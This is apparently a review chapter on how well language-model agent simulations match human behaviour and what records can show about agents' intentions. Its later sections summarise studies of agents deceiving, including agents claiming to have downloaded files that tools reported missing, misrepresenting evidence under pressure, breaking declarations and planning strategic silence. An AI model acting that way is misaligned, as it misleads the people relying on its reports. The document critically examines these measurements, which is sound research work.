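The organisers also had a language model read the logs and rate each agent from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency. Higher ratings correlated with higher returns, and the organisers take this as a sign that cooperative behaviour and good performance often coincide. The correlation could be convergent evidence, since the ratings and the returns come from different procedures.

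The two procedures are not fully independent. The logs can show who closed a deal, and a rater who sees a good result may give credit for fairness or consistency that the conversation doesn't justify, which psychologists call a halo effect. Both measures also rely on a language model, because the reward model scored the outcomes. If both models favour polite, fluent speech, the scores will agree partly for that reason.

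A language model also wrote the published summaries of behaviour, and they show how poorly such judgements can distinguish between cases. One summary credits Maeve with "cooperative intent" after she reaches a deal, and another says the same of Ivy Mossheart after she fails to reach one. Maeve's summary praises her flexibility but doesn't mention that she offered the apples for less than she claimed to have paid.

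Human raters could check the model's ratings by reading transcripts that stop just before the outcome. If their fairness ratings agree with the model's and still predict returns, the link between fairness and returns can't come from knowing the outcome. Raters should also be able to tell the traits apart. A merchant can be consistently unfair, so if fairness and consistency rise and fall together across agents, the ten ratings may reflect a single impression of how pleasant each agent sounds.

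## Comparing simulated groups with human groups

The Concordia Contest ranked agents against one another, but researchers who want to model a real market also have to compare their agents with people. Group-level results, such as the share of moves that were cooperative, are the easiest to compare because published experiments usually report them.

### Totals, individuals and rules

A match between the totals of a simulated group and a human group is weak evidence that their individual members behave alike. Suppose ten human merchants give full weight in 40% of their sales. Four might always give full weight and six never, or each might do so 40% of the time. A simulation in which every merchant gives full weight 40% of the time would match the total in either case. But if the real market has four honest merchants and six cheats, that simulation can't show what happens when customers learn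 whom to avoid.

Comparing the spread between individuals would reveal this error. It would still not show how each merchant responds to the others, and most interventions work through such responses. Let $m$ be the share of a group that cooperated in the last round, and suppose each member cooperates in the next round with probability $a + bm$. The group then settles where

$$m^* = a + bm^*, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

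A group with $a = 0.08$ and $b = 0.8$ settles at 40% cooperation, and so does a group with $a = 0.36$ and $b = 0.1$. If a campaign raises $a$ by 0.02 in both, the first group, whose members react strongly to one another, rises to 50%, while the second reaches only about 42%. A researcher who had checked only the original cooperation rate could not tell which forecast to believe.

Checking only the individual agents is no safer. If the agents in the strongly reactive group are each two percentage points too willing to cooperate, an error too small to notice in a single agent, the group ends up ten points too cooperative. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) use the term "micro-to-macro validity gap" for this problem, in which interaction can amplify small errors in individual agents or draw a whole population towards the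 same behaviour. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, found several papers that overlooked the gap. In one social-media simulation, for example, the researchers treated the agents' ability to write realistic posts as support for their account of how opinions spread.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma on a network

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, compared LLM agents with people at all three levels. Their human data came from an experiment in which people repeatedly played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other was a heterogeneous network of 604 players with between two and sixteen neighbours each. Theory predicted more cooperation on the heterogeneous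 network, but people cooperated about equally on both. In a control condition, the experimenters reshuffled the neighbours every round.

The simulation put a language-model agent in each position. Each agent chose one action for all its neighbours and earned 7 units from each neighbour if both cooperated, 10 if it defected against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. The prompt labelled the two actions green and brown, described the neighbours as human and instructed the agent to maximise its own earnings. From the second round on, the prompt also listed what the agent and its neighbours had chosen and earned in the previous round.

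The researchers tried nine open-weight models on the lattice and found that the models' cooperation rates varied widely. They chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because its curve was closest to the human one. Llama 4's fit to the lattice total is therefore partly a result of selection. The other conditions and the comparisons of individuals and rules are fairer tests.

| Condition | Mean cooperation: people / agents | Standard deviation between individuals: people / agents | Error in the rule after defecting | Error in the rule after cooperating |
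|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 / 0.291 | 0.170 / 0.069 | 0.237 | 0.397 |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 / 0.238 | 0.209 / 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.341 |
| Heterogeneous, fixed neighbours | 0.405 / 0.314 | 0.158 / 0.148 | 0.177 | 0.355 |
| Heterogeneous, reshuffled | 0.322 / 0.361 | 0.209 / 0.089 | 0.107 | 0.217 |

*The errors are root-mean-square differences between the probabilities that people and agents cooperate, given what their neighbours have just done.*

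With fixed neighbours, cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and the two curves correlated at about 0.6. However, the agents cooperated 8 to 9 percentage points less than people, and round-to-round changes correlated only weakly (0.28 on the lattice and 0.15 on the heterogeneous network). The agents also reproduced the surprising human finding that the shape of the network made little difference, but only with fixed neighbours. When the neighbours changed every round, agents cooperated 12 points more on the heterogeneous network than on the lattice, compared with 3 points for people.

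The agents on the lattice were far too alike. If every player cooperated independently with the same probability $p$ in each of $T$ rounds, the standard deviation of their cooperation rates would be $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$. For $p = 0.291$ and, say, fifty rounds, that is 0.064. The agents' standard deviation was 0.069, so they differed from one another little more than they would by chance alone. Varying the sampling temperature between agents did not help, and Qwen3, the second-best model, also produced too little variety.

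The design made this result likely. Every agent in the main runs was described identically, as a high-school student, and each later prompt covered only the previous round, so agents had little way to develop lasting differences except through their positions in the network. That probably explains why their spread came close to the human one on the heterogeneous network, where some agents had eight times as many neighbours as others. Human spread was similar on both networks, so the number of neighbours doesn't seem to explain why people differed. Agents with distinct personalities might have matched humans better, but the study varied only whether the prompt mentioned being a student, a gender or both.

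The study's main measure of variety needs some care too. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ranked the people and the agents from least to most cooperative and averaged the gaps between those of equal rank:

$$W_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|P^{\text{people}}_{(k)} - P^{\text{agents}}_{(k)}\right|$$

where $P_{(k)}$ is the cooperation rate of the player at rank $k$. On the heterogeneous network with fixed neighbours, this distance was 0.091. Identical coin-flippers with the human mean scored better, at 0.074, and the researchers concluded that the agents lacked human-like variety. But the difference between the two means is also 0.091, so practically the whole distance comes from the agents' low level of cooperation. The coin-flippers had the right level by construction. Subtracting each group's mean before comparing them would separate the two problems.

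The agents differed most clearly from people in their decision rule. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, with one line for people who had cooperated and another for those who had defected. The agents' responses were often steeper and did not consistently follow a line. On the fixed lattice, the agents' slope after defection had the opposite sign to the human one. Errors were generally largest after an agent had cooperated. Twenty repeated runs with fixed neighbours gave almost the same curves, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

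Some people in the original experiment may have chosen at random, so the researchers replaced a share of the agents with players who cooperated half the time whatever happened. On the lattice, 20% random players raised the correlation between round-to-round changes from 0.28 to 0.47. With 60%, the typical error in the group curve fell from 0.098 to 0.049, so a population in which most players ignored their neighbours matched the human total twice as closely as one made up only of language-model agents. The researchers don't propose adding random players as a correction. The result is a good reason not to accept a matching total as evidence that agents decide as people do.

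### Punishing someone else's selfishness

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) started with a simple Concordia agent running on GPT-4o and added components until it reproduced the findings of a human experiment. They counted a finding as reproduced if the effect was statistically significant and had the same direction as in people.

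Their first target was a 2016 experiment by Jordan and colleagues on third-party punishment. A player with ten dollars gives nothing to another player. An onlooker may pay two dollars to take six from the selfish player. A newcomer who knows what the onlooker did then decides how much money to send them. The experimenter triples this amount, and the onlooker chooses how much to return. People sent more to onlookers who had punished, and those onlookers returned more.

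The simplest agent summarised its observations, assessed the situation and made a decision. Every such agent punished, so there were no non-punishers to compare. Cross and colleagues got some variation by adding personas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but newcomers still trusted punishers and non-punishers equally. Newcomers trusted the two groups differently only with a "theory of mind" component, which prompted the agent to consider what kind of person the partner was and how they might respond.

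| Share of available money, in % (standard deviation) | People | Agents with personas | Agents with personas and theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 61.9 (37.4) | 48.5 (17.1) | 50.0 (12.8) |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45.5 (38.2) | 48.0 (18.8) | 41.0 (15.7) |
| Returned by punishers | 45.3 (22.5) | 59.0 (12.2) | 55.0 (8.9) |
| Returned by non-punishers | 36.9 (26.0) | 48.9 (13.0) | 45.0 (10.8) |

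The full agents sent punishers 9.0 points more than non-punishers, just over half the human difference of 16.5. In standard deviations, though, the agents' effect was larger, at roughly 0.63 compared with 0.44 for humans. For the money returned, the effects were about 1.0 for agents and 0.35 for humans. The agents' effects are larger on this measure because their responses varied less, which also makes the criterion for success easy to meet. With 400 runs and a standard error of 1.57, an effect of about 3 points, less than a fifth of the human one, would have been significant.

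The finding that punishers are more trustworthy follows partly from the prompts. Each persona included a "cooperation tendency", which the agent read before deciding whether to punish and how much to return, so an agent described as cooperative was likely to return more. The model still had to treat costly punishment as something a cooperative person does, which it might not have done. The theory-of-mind prompt also told the newcomer to consider the partner's past actions, of which the punishment decision was the obvious one, but it left the model to decide whether a punisher was fair or vindictive.

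Cross and colleagues then used the agents to predict what would happen if punishment were anonymous. 64.8% of onlookers punished when newcomers would learn of the decision, compared with 48.9% when it stayed private. The researchers attribute the 16-point difference to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment largely to intrinsic moral motives. That is a reasonable hypothesis about people, but the agents' intrinsic motives came from their personas. These included an altruistic charity director and a ruthless executive, so a different mixture would probably have changed the 48.9% figure.

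### Gossip and exclusion

The second target, a 2014 study by Feinberg and colleagues, used a public-goods game. In each round, four players receive ten points each and decide how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally, so each point a player contributes returns only half a point to that player, although the group gains. In one version, players can send notes about a group member to that person's future partners. In another, they can also vote to exclude someone from a round.

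Cross and colleagues identified six findings to reproduce. Gossip led to higher contributions than the basic game, and gossip with exclusion led to higher contributions than either the basic game or gossip alone. Over the rounds, contributions rose in the version with exclusion and fell in the other two.

| Contribution over six rounds, out of 60 (standard deviation) | People | Agents with personas and theory of mind | The same agents with strategy added | The same agents with emotion added |
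|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 17.5 (16.3) | 27.4 (12.4) | 12.5 (6.5) | 29.1 (10.5) |
| Gossip | 29.8 (16.5) | 35.5 (10.2) | 30.4 (4.3) | 36.8 (8.3) |
| Gossip and exclusion | 42.9 (14.8) | 36.7 (8.2) | 35.8 (6.6) | 34.6 (8.1) |

The agents from the punishment study reproduced three of the six human results. Their contributions didn't fall as people's did in the basic game or with gossip alone, and adding exclusion didn't raise contributions significantly further. With a component that prompted them to reflect on strategy, the agents reproduced five of the results, missing only the decline under gossip. A component that prompted them to say how they felt worsened the match, because contributions then rose in every version of the game and were higher with gossip alone than with gossip and exclusion.

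The sizes of the effects matched less well than their directions. Exclusion added 13.1 points to the effect of gossip among people but only 5.4 among agents with the strategy component. The share of variance associated with this difference was still similar, at 0.34 and 0.31, because the agents varied so little. Reporting only the share of variance would have made the match look much closer than it was.

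The new prediction was that letting players talk before each round would raise contributions further. Among agents who already had gossip and exclusion, discussion raised the average from 35.8 to 38.2, mostly in the first round. People in the original study averaged 42.9 without any discussion, so 38.2 isn't a usable forecast of how much people would give. The simulation supports only the prediction that discussion raises contributions, which one would also expect from Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that make their own rules. The prediction about anonymity was also to be expected, since earlier work had suggested that people punish even when nobody will know. Cross and colleagues tested neither prediction on people, though they call this the best next step.

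### Validation or fitting

If a researcher adds components to a simulation until it reproduces a known human result, the same human data can't independently confirm the model, because they were used to choose it. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, recall John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters. A prompt component is more flexible than a numerical parameter because it can contain any instruction.

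The strategy component shows how this can happen. Its prompt included an instruction to focus on selfishly maximising earnings and a question about whether agents should cooperate more or less as the rounds went on, given their condition. The missing findings were that contributions change over the rounds and that exclusion adds to gossip. The prompt drew attention to the relevant variables and supplied the selfish motive that makes contributions fall, although it didn't state the findings.

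The comparison is still somewhat informative. The failure of the emotion component shows that not every addition produces the desired result, and important patterns disappeared when personas or theory of mind were removed. These tests show what GPT-4o agents need to behave in a certain way. A newer model might think about its partner without being prompted, which would make the theory-of-mind component unnecessary even though people had not changed.

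The paper's most informative test is probably the one in which the agents reproduced three of six findings, because the researchers had chosen the agents' combination of components for a different experiment. They also reran the punishment experiment with the final combination, and both effects remained. But the strategy prompt there only briefly asked about the best strategy for reward and left out the instruction to be selfish, so the agents were not quite the same.

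A stricter design would use one set of human experiments to settle the full wording of the prompts, then run the agents once on another set. The comparison would include effect sizes and the spread between individuals. The experiments should include some in which people showed no effect, because otherwise a simulation that finds an effect everywhere would score well.

### Had the model read the studies?

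Holding back an experiment is less useful if the model's training data included descriptions of it, a problem called training-data contamination. The punishment study appeared in *Nature* and the gossip study in *Psychological Science* years before GPT-4o was released, so the model's training text very probably described both. Cross and colleagues report no check for contamination. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used colour names to make their game harder to recognise, but they did not test whether this worked, and the prompt still contained the payoffs, worked examples and references to the participants' screen.

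Contamination is hard to define in this setting. A model that has memorised the result of an experiment is no use for predicting it. A model may also identify a task as a public-goods game and reproduce how people usually play it, or it may have learned from novels and forum posts how people treat someone who cheats. This last kind of knowledge is the reason for using language models as simulated people. Contamination is most obvious in simulations of historical events, because a model may complete the events from memory, as Larooij and Törnberg point out. Hua and colleagues simulated the world wars and compared a version that concealed the countries' identities with one that revealed them.

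Without the strategy component, the agents didn't reproduce falling contributions, one of the best-known results of public-goods experiments. This suggests that they weren't just reciting known results. But a model may know a result and use it only when a prompt makes it relevant, so the strategy component could have succeeded because the agents reasoned about the game or because they remembered how such games go.

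Changing the experiment so that the remembered answer is wrong would help to show whether agents reason about their earnings or follow the textbook pattern. If the experimenter multiplied the common fund by five instead of two, each contributed point would return 1.25 points to the contributor, so a selfish player should contribute everything. An agent that reasons about its earnings should then stop reducing its contributions, whereas an agent that follows the textbook pattern would keep reducing them. The agents could also face an experiment that nobody had published when the developers collected the training data. The predictions about anonymity and discussion come fairly close to this, at least for the exact numbers, but they can't serve as a test without human data.

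### How most simulations are validated

Both studies compared their agents with human measurements, which many of the papers in Larooij and Törnberg's review did not do. The review covered literature up to March 2025 and included 35 papers that used several interacting language-model agents to represent human behaviour. Subjective validation was the only primary method in 22 of these papers, and 15 of those 22 used no other kind of validation.

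Much of this evidence showed only that the simulations seemed plausible. In 14 papers, experts, paid online workers or language models judged the output, for instance by rating whether an agent was believable or guessing whether a person had written a conversation. The reviewers are especially critical of using language models to judge the realism of language-model agents. Their subjective category also includes loose comparisons with known social patterns, such as noticing that a simulated network developed echo chambers. Such a comparison is stronger evidence than an impression of realism, but the researcher can usually choose the pattern after seeing the results.

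Quantitative comparisons may also be uninformative if they measure something irrelevant to the simulation's purpose. For example, a simulation of social media might aim to show how a recommendation algorithm affects polarisation. Some studies of this kind compared the wording of simulated posts with that of real ones, but wording matters little if the algorithm responds to likes and replies. In that case, the study would do better to check when users react to one another. Larooij and Törnberg apply a standard from older simulation research, operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose.

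Researchers who reviewed 35 papers on simulations with language-model agents doubt that language models solve the problems of agent-based modelling. Critics complained that the older agents followed crude rules and that researchers rarely tied those rules to data. Language models address the first complaint by making agents seem more human, but they make the second harder to answer. Nobody can inspect the rule an agent follows, its portrayal of a social group may be a stereotype, and each run costs much more than a run of a conventional model. None of the papers included the sensitivity analysis that the reviewers considered necessary, and most relied on a single run.

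Researchers could trust older models if they were carefully calibrated to data or as simple as Schelling's model of segregation. The reviewers see obstacles to both for language-model agents. Their counts, however, mainly reflect poor practice in a young field. The network study shows that researchers can make detailed comparisons with human data, even though its agents failed several of them. The objection that a language model is too opaque to explain a pattern is more fundamental, because better comparisons with human behaviour wouldn't remove it.

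### Exploring possibilities and explaining causes

Some uses of simulations don't require an explanation. Zhao and colleagues describe a project in which Li and colleagues spent a year designing simulations with a university's emergency planners. The planners didn't trust the simulations as forecasts. But when simulated people behaved wrongly, the planners noticed and brought up things they knew from experience, such as the need for wheelchair ramps during an evacuation. Errors did little harm because the planners could recognise them from experience, which a researcher exploring a society that nobody has observed can't do.

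Taillandier and colleagues accept exploratory simulations if the pattern survives a robustness audit that includes different models and if outside data can refute the resulting hypothesis. The rate of cooperation in the network study varied so much among the nine models that it is a poor basis for a hypothesis. The lack of variety between agents is a better basis, though the researchers checked it in only two models. For research into causes, Taillandier and colleagues recommend placing language models inside simulations with explicit rules, but they warn that a rigorous environment can make the agents in it seem more credible than they are. They think current methods do not support precise forecasts, such as predictions of election results.

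Zhao and colleagues offer a way to work out which kind of claim a simulation can support. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers correctly, but that isn't how most people multiply. Reproducing a result is therefore different from explaining how it comes about. Their Mechanism Plausibility Scale has four levels:

- **Level 0:** the simulation runs, but its designers have not defined a pattern that it should produce.
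- **Level 1:** it reproduces a defined pattern, such as falling cooperation.
- **Level 2:** its designers also propose which parts of the simulation correspond to which real causes.
- **Level 3:** they add evidence that could count against that proposal.

A higher level isn't better for every purpose. The paper places Schelling's model at level 2 because its thresholds for moving house don't come from data. The Llama 4 population belongs at about level 1 on this scale because it reproduces part of a pattern. It gives no basis for predicting what people would do if the payoffs changed.

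The norm-enforcement simulations go further, because Cross and colleagues propose that the agents' components correspond to human thought processes and test the agents with components removed, which could qualify the simulations for level 3. But removing a component shows only whether the simulation depends on it, whereas the hypothesis is about people. Giving human newcomers a distracting task while they decide how much to send would test the hypothesis more directly. If reasoning about the partner produces the extra trust in punishers, the distraction should reduce that extra trust.

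Two reviewers independently rated 15 papers with an early version of the scale and agreed only slightly. Their weighted kappa was 0.207, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They then clarified the instructions and rated claims about individual agents separately from claims about the group. Agreement rose to 0.503 for the agents but only to 0.255 for the group. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reason may be that papers specify what an individual agent should do more clearly than what the group should do. If so, readers have to guess what a simulated society was supposed to reproduce. Zhao and colleagues therefore turned the scale into a checklist that researchers can fill in for their own simulations.

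## What behaviour can and cannot show about internal states

Agents that match people's behaviour in every published experiment may still reach their choices differently from people. Whether this matters depends on whether the construct is an outcome, a disposition or an internal state. An outcome is something that happened in the simulation, such as a sale. A disposition is what an agent would do under given conditions, such as giving customers the full weight they paid for when nobody checks. An internal state is something the model represents or computes while it produces an action, such as an intention to mislead a customer.

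A good record is enough to establish whether an outcome occurred. If both sides agreed on the price and the code transferred the coins, Maeve made a sale, and no evidence about the model's internal states could show otherwise.

Dispositions are harder to study than observed behaviour because they also cover situations that never arose. Researchers can still study them through behaviour alone, by creating some of those situations and seeing what the agent does. Cooperation without an observer is especially hard to test, since someone has to record the choice. A researcher can only give the agent reason to think nobody is watching, and an agent that recognises the set-up as an experiment may still act as if it were being watched.

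Even complete behavioural data may be consistent with several explanations of an internal state. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires different evidence for different claims. Researchers who describe a language model's behaviour in psychological terms need reliable scores and behavioural evidence about how it arrives at its answers. Those who present the language model as a model of human cognition also need interventions, such as disabling part of the network. Findings about deceptive intent are hard to classify under this scheme because they look like descriptions of behaviour, but an intention is part of the process that produces the behaviour.

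### Two runs with the same record

Suppose the ledger shows that Maeve paid one coin per apple, but she tells a customer that she paid two. Her claim is false, and the record is enough to establish that. To call it deception in the full sense, a researcher also has to show that she intended to mislead him. Zhu and Chang give a short argument about properties that an evaluator's data leave out, and it extends to intentions:

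1. Let $\tau$ be everything that happened in a run, including the model's computations, and let $\phi(\tau)$ be the record that the researcher keeps. Let $z(\tau)$ be 1 if Maeve intended to deceive and 0 if she did not.
2. Suppose that two runs have the same record, $\phi(\tau_1) = \phi(\tau_2)$, but $z(\tau_1) = 1$ and $z(\tau_2) = 0$. In one, the model works out from the ledger that a false cost would raise the price. In the other, it produces a familiar haggling line without using the ledger.
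3. Suppose also that some statistic $f$ recovers the intention from the record in every run, so that $f(\phi(\tau)) = z(\tau)$.
4. In these two runs $f$ has the same input, so it must give the same output. But it would have to give 1 for one run and 0 for the other. No such $f$ exists.

The statistic could be an average, a regression or a language model's rating of the transcript. Zhu and Chang give the example of whether a seller used a buyer's private budget to set the price. Keeping the full transcript helps if it contains the missing fact. It may not reveal an agent's intention, because two runs with different intentions may have identical transcripts.

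The argument rules out exact recovery, but a record can still make one explanation more probable. Let $H_1$ be the explanation that Maeve lies for profit, $H_2$ the explanation that she repeats a haggling line, and $r$ the record. Then

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid r)}{P(H_2 \mid r)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(r \mid H_1)}{P(r \mid H_2)}$$

Suppose a merchant named Maeve falsely quotes two coins, and she may be either lying for profit or just repeating a line. If merchants who lie for profit give this quote in 90% of runs and merchants who repeat the line give it in 30%, a single false quote triples the odds that Maeve is lying for profit. If both kinds of merchant give it in 90% of runs, the quote leaves the odds unchanged, and so would a thousand more runs under the same conditions.

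### Changing what the merchant stands to gain

A researcher can often tell such explanations apart by changing the conditions. Maeve might also have lost track of what she paid, so there are three possible explanations for her false claim. The table shows what each one predicts she will say about the cost.

| What the researcher changes | Lies for profit | Misremembers the cost | Repeats a haggling line |
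|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two coins | Two coins | Two coins |
| A market rule fixes the price | One coin | Two coins | Two coins |
| The prompt repeats the true cost just before she speaks | Two coins | One coin | Two coins |
| Her business partner asks instead of a customer | One coin | Two coins | One coin |

The explanations predict the same behaviour in the original market and different behaviour in the others. Scripted merchants with known aims, like the scripted sellers in the hotel audit, could confirm that the scoring detects these patterns.

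The predictions depend on each change having only its intended effect. But fixing the price also alters the prompt, and the new wording might make the model more formal and so more accurate. The table may also omit some explanations. For example, a model that imitates a profit-seeking liar in a story would behave the same way as an actual profit-seeking liar in all four rows.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, used paired conditions on a much larger scale. They wrote 1,532 tasks for agents in professional settings, each in a neutral version and a version with an inducement to deceive, which could be pressure, a reward, weak checking or conflicting goals. Both versions contained the same facts, materials and tools. If a tool reported that a file did not exist and the agent claimed to have downloaded it, that counted as deception.

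Inducements raised the deception rate of all nine models in all three families of tasks. In long tasks, the average rise was 55.7 percentage points, with Grok 4.5 going from 3.1% to 99.6% and Claude Opus 5 from 58.3% to 83.3%. Grok looked much more honest than Claude in the neutral version but less honest in the version with inducements, a reversal that a study with only one version would have missed.

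The relevant facts were in the prompt, so the agents could not have been ignorant of them in the ordinary sense. They could have lost track of them, but they had the same chance to do so in both versions, so forgetting is a poor explanation of the whole increase. Instruction-following is a better alternative explanation. In one example of a conflict, the agent's department requires it to preserve an earlier conclusion that the evidence now contradicts. An agent that complies misrepresents the evidence, but it may be doing what it was told rather than pursuing an aim of its own.

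Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed, but their judge, Claude Fable 5, mainly assesses whether the agent misrepresented the facts it had. Its verdicts matched the combined judgement of human annotators in 97 of 100 sampled cases. This agreement supports the scoring of misrepresentation, but it doesn't establish that the misrepresentation was goal-directed, because the annotators were looking at the same behaviour.

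### When a broken declaration counts as a lie

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) tested deception in a game about war and shared resources. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini built industry and armies, attacked their neighbours and used up a common biosphere. Throughout the game, the researchers misled the agents with prompts falsely suggesting that green industry could restore the biosphere. They measured the agents' own lies separately, by comparing what each agent declared about its next attack with what it did a turn later.

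An agent could break a declaration in three ways. It could bluff by announcing an attack and making none, create a diversion by attacking someone other than the announced target, or promise peace and then attack, which the researchers called a backstab. Across about 18,700 declarations, 44% were false when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65% when it allowed lying. The researchers conclude that deception emerged without permission and that permission increased it.

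However, a statement about the future is a lie only if the speaker doesn't mean it at the time. An honest agent would produce the same mismatch if it changed its mind between the declaration and the attack, for example because the intended target had built a larger army or another neighbour had become an easier target. The 44% is therefore a rate of broken declarations, which could include many changes of plan.

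Diversions doubled, from 17% to 34% of declarations, when agents had permission to lie. This is some evidence of lying, because permission shouldn't make neighbours' armies change more often. But permission might also have made agents care less about keeping to what they had honestly declared. When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, the overall rate of diversions hardly changed, although a strategic liar would have had more to lose. Agents may not have considered their reputations, but this result fits frequent changes of mind better than strategic lying.

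Backstabs made up only 0.4% to 2% of declarations, and the researchers infer that agents tend to avoid direct betrayal. But that share depends on how often agents promised peace. If, hypothetically, only 4% of declarations were promises of peace, a backstab share of 2% would mean that agents broke half of their promises. The percentage of peace promises that agents broke would be a better measure.

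Changing the order of events could remove much of this ambiguity. An agent could choose its attack first, the code could lock in the choice, and the agent could then declare its choice to its neighbours. A false declaration would misstate a decision the agent had already made. The agent might still have misread its own choice, so researchers would need to check that it could report the choice correctly when it had no reason to lie.

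Bhandary and colleagues also simulated agents that followed fixed numerical rules for production and attack. They ran many of these simulations and, for each language-model experiment, selected the 1% that matched it best. The selected simulations reproduced the attack rate and roughly how resources changed over time, although their agents had nothing resembling a belief about a neighbour. They did not reproduce how the language-model agents responded to different prompts. Two very different mechanisms thus produced similar totals, and telling them apart required new conditions.

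### Deception among agents with a shared goal

Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, removed most of the game's formal structure. Their GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources, received their goals through a story and wrote messages freely. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. Some groups had fully aligned goals, while others had competing or mixed goals. The results cover 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round.

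*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a thesis, reports that fully aligned agents deceived in 28.65% of messages, compared with 21.65% for competitive agents and 19.31% for mixed groups. This is strange if deception means misleading someone for gain, because aligned agents have little to gain from it. The thesis scores deception by comparing messages with a log of what the agents have discovered. A message can contradict that log because the sender intends to mislead, but it can also do so because the model has confused two places or filled a gap with a plausible detail.

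Fabrication became two to seven times as frequent from the early rounds to the late ones, as the settlement's supplies ran down. Scarcity may have given agents a motive to lie, but the history is also longer in late rounds, so a model has more to mix up. A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping supplies plentiful to the end, or by giving agents a fresh and accurate summary in every round. If the summaries removed most of the false messages, those messages were probably errors rather than lies.

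The measured gap in deception also depends on whether it is calculated per message or per opportunity to deceive, because competitive agents often stopped communicating and hoarded what they found. In a hypothetical ten-round game, an aligned agent sends ten messages, three of them false, and a competitive agent sends four, one of them false. Their rates per message are similar, at 30% and 25%, but the aligned agent misleads in three of the ten rounds and the competitive agent in only one. In the study, the gap between aligned and competitive agents was 0.65 standard deviations per message and 2.22 per opportunity to deceive.

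Shi and colleagues also classified rounds as premeditated or impulsive, using a language-model judge according to the thesis. About 19% of the classified rounds were premeditated among aligned agents, and about 80% among competitive agents. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, the agents sent no deceptive message but had planned to withhold something. The researchers call this strategic silence and argue that a classifier of messages can't detect it.

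Silence can deceive, for example when a fruit seller doesn't mention rot under the skin to a customer who relies on her to disclose it. But a competitor who keeps a good source of food to itself has not necessarily misled anyone. To count silence as deception, researchers need to specify what the others could reasonably expect to hear, and ideally show that the silence gave them a false belief. Otherwise, they will count some ordinary secrecy among competitive agents as planned deception.

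### Private plans and premeditation

Earlier experiments by the same group had found far more premeditation. For Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, five agents played a game for ten rounds, and each round had three stages. An agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. The researchers compared GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, and calculated

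$$\text{premeditation rate} = \frac{\text{broken announcements that already differed from the private plan}}{\text{all broken announcements}}$$

The rate exceeded 90% in the games where agents broke their announcements most often. (The formula can also count a case in which the action matches neither the plan nor the announcement, which the text of the paper excludes. These high rates come from games with only two actions, where that can't happen.)

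The protocol may have helped produce this result. The planning prompt asked each agent what it planned to do and, separately, what it would say in public, which suggests that the two might differ. The later prompts showed the agent its plan again before it announced and before it acted. Since a language model tends to continue a text consistently, a plan to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one makes both steps more likely. All three prompts also told the agent to be strategic and maximise its outcome.

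The protocol does not automatically produce premeditation. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to bear a cost or everyone loses, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements counted as premeditated by this measure. Shi and colleagues call what they measure self-reported premeditation, because the written plan may not reflect the computation behind the action.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's one-shot experiments, which had no such planning stage and assigned agents their announcements. In those experiments, according to Shi's thesis, most broken promises came without any written sign that the agent was aware of deceiving. The group therefore found mostly unreflective deception when promises were assigned, planned false promises when agents wrote plans, and planned silence when agents could decide whether to speak. The experiments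 also used different games and some different models, so the protocol may not explain the whole change.

To test directly whether written plans affect agents' actions, a researcher could run the same game with and without the planning stage. The researcher could also have agents write plans but not see them again, or secretly replace a plan to order the expensive dish with a plan to order the cheap one. If the agent then ordered the cheap dish, the written plan would have helped cause the action, but the researcher would still not know what led the model to write the original plan.

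*When Agents Lie* also shows that a broken announcement can reveal little about motive. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill. Each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements in 96.7% of cases by ordering the expensive dish, and earned 2.00 each. Llama 4 agents broke theirs in 98.4% of cases by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and earned 2.99. Both groups were highly deceptive by the study's measure, but the Llama agents' orders made their fellow diners better off.

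In the same game, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama behaves as if it treats other players' announcements as commitments, and orders the cheap dish when they announce it. But in all-Llama groups, the agents ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one. A general preference for the cheap dish would explain much of this without any trust in the announcements. Having the Claude agents announce the expensive dish would help to distinguish the two explanations, because Llama should switch dishes if it trusts them but not if it simply prefers the cheap dish.

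### Acting on another character's beliefs

Trust and deception both seem to require theory of mind, a grasp of what others believe. The Concordia study *Doing Things with Words* tested for this ability in 200 short simulations with GPT-4o mini. In one, a character asks, "Can you open the window?" The handle is broken, and who knows this differs between versions. The listener then chooses from four actions.

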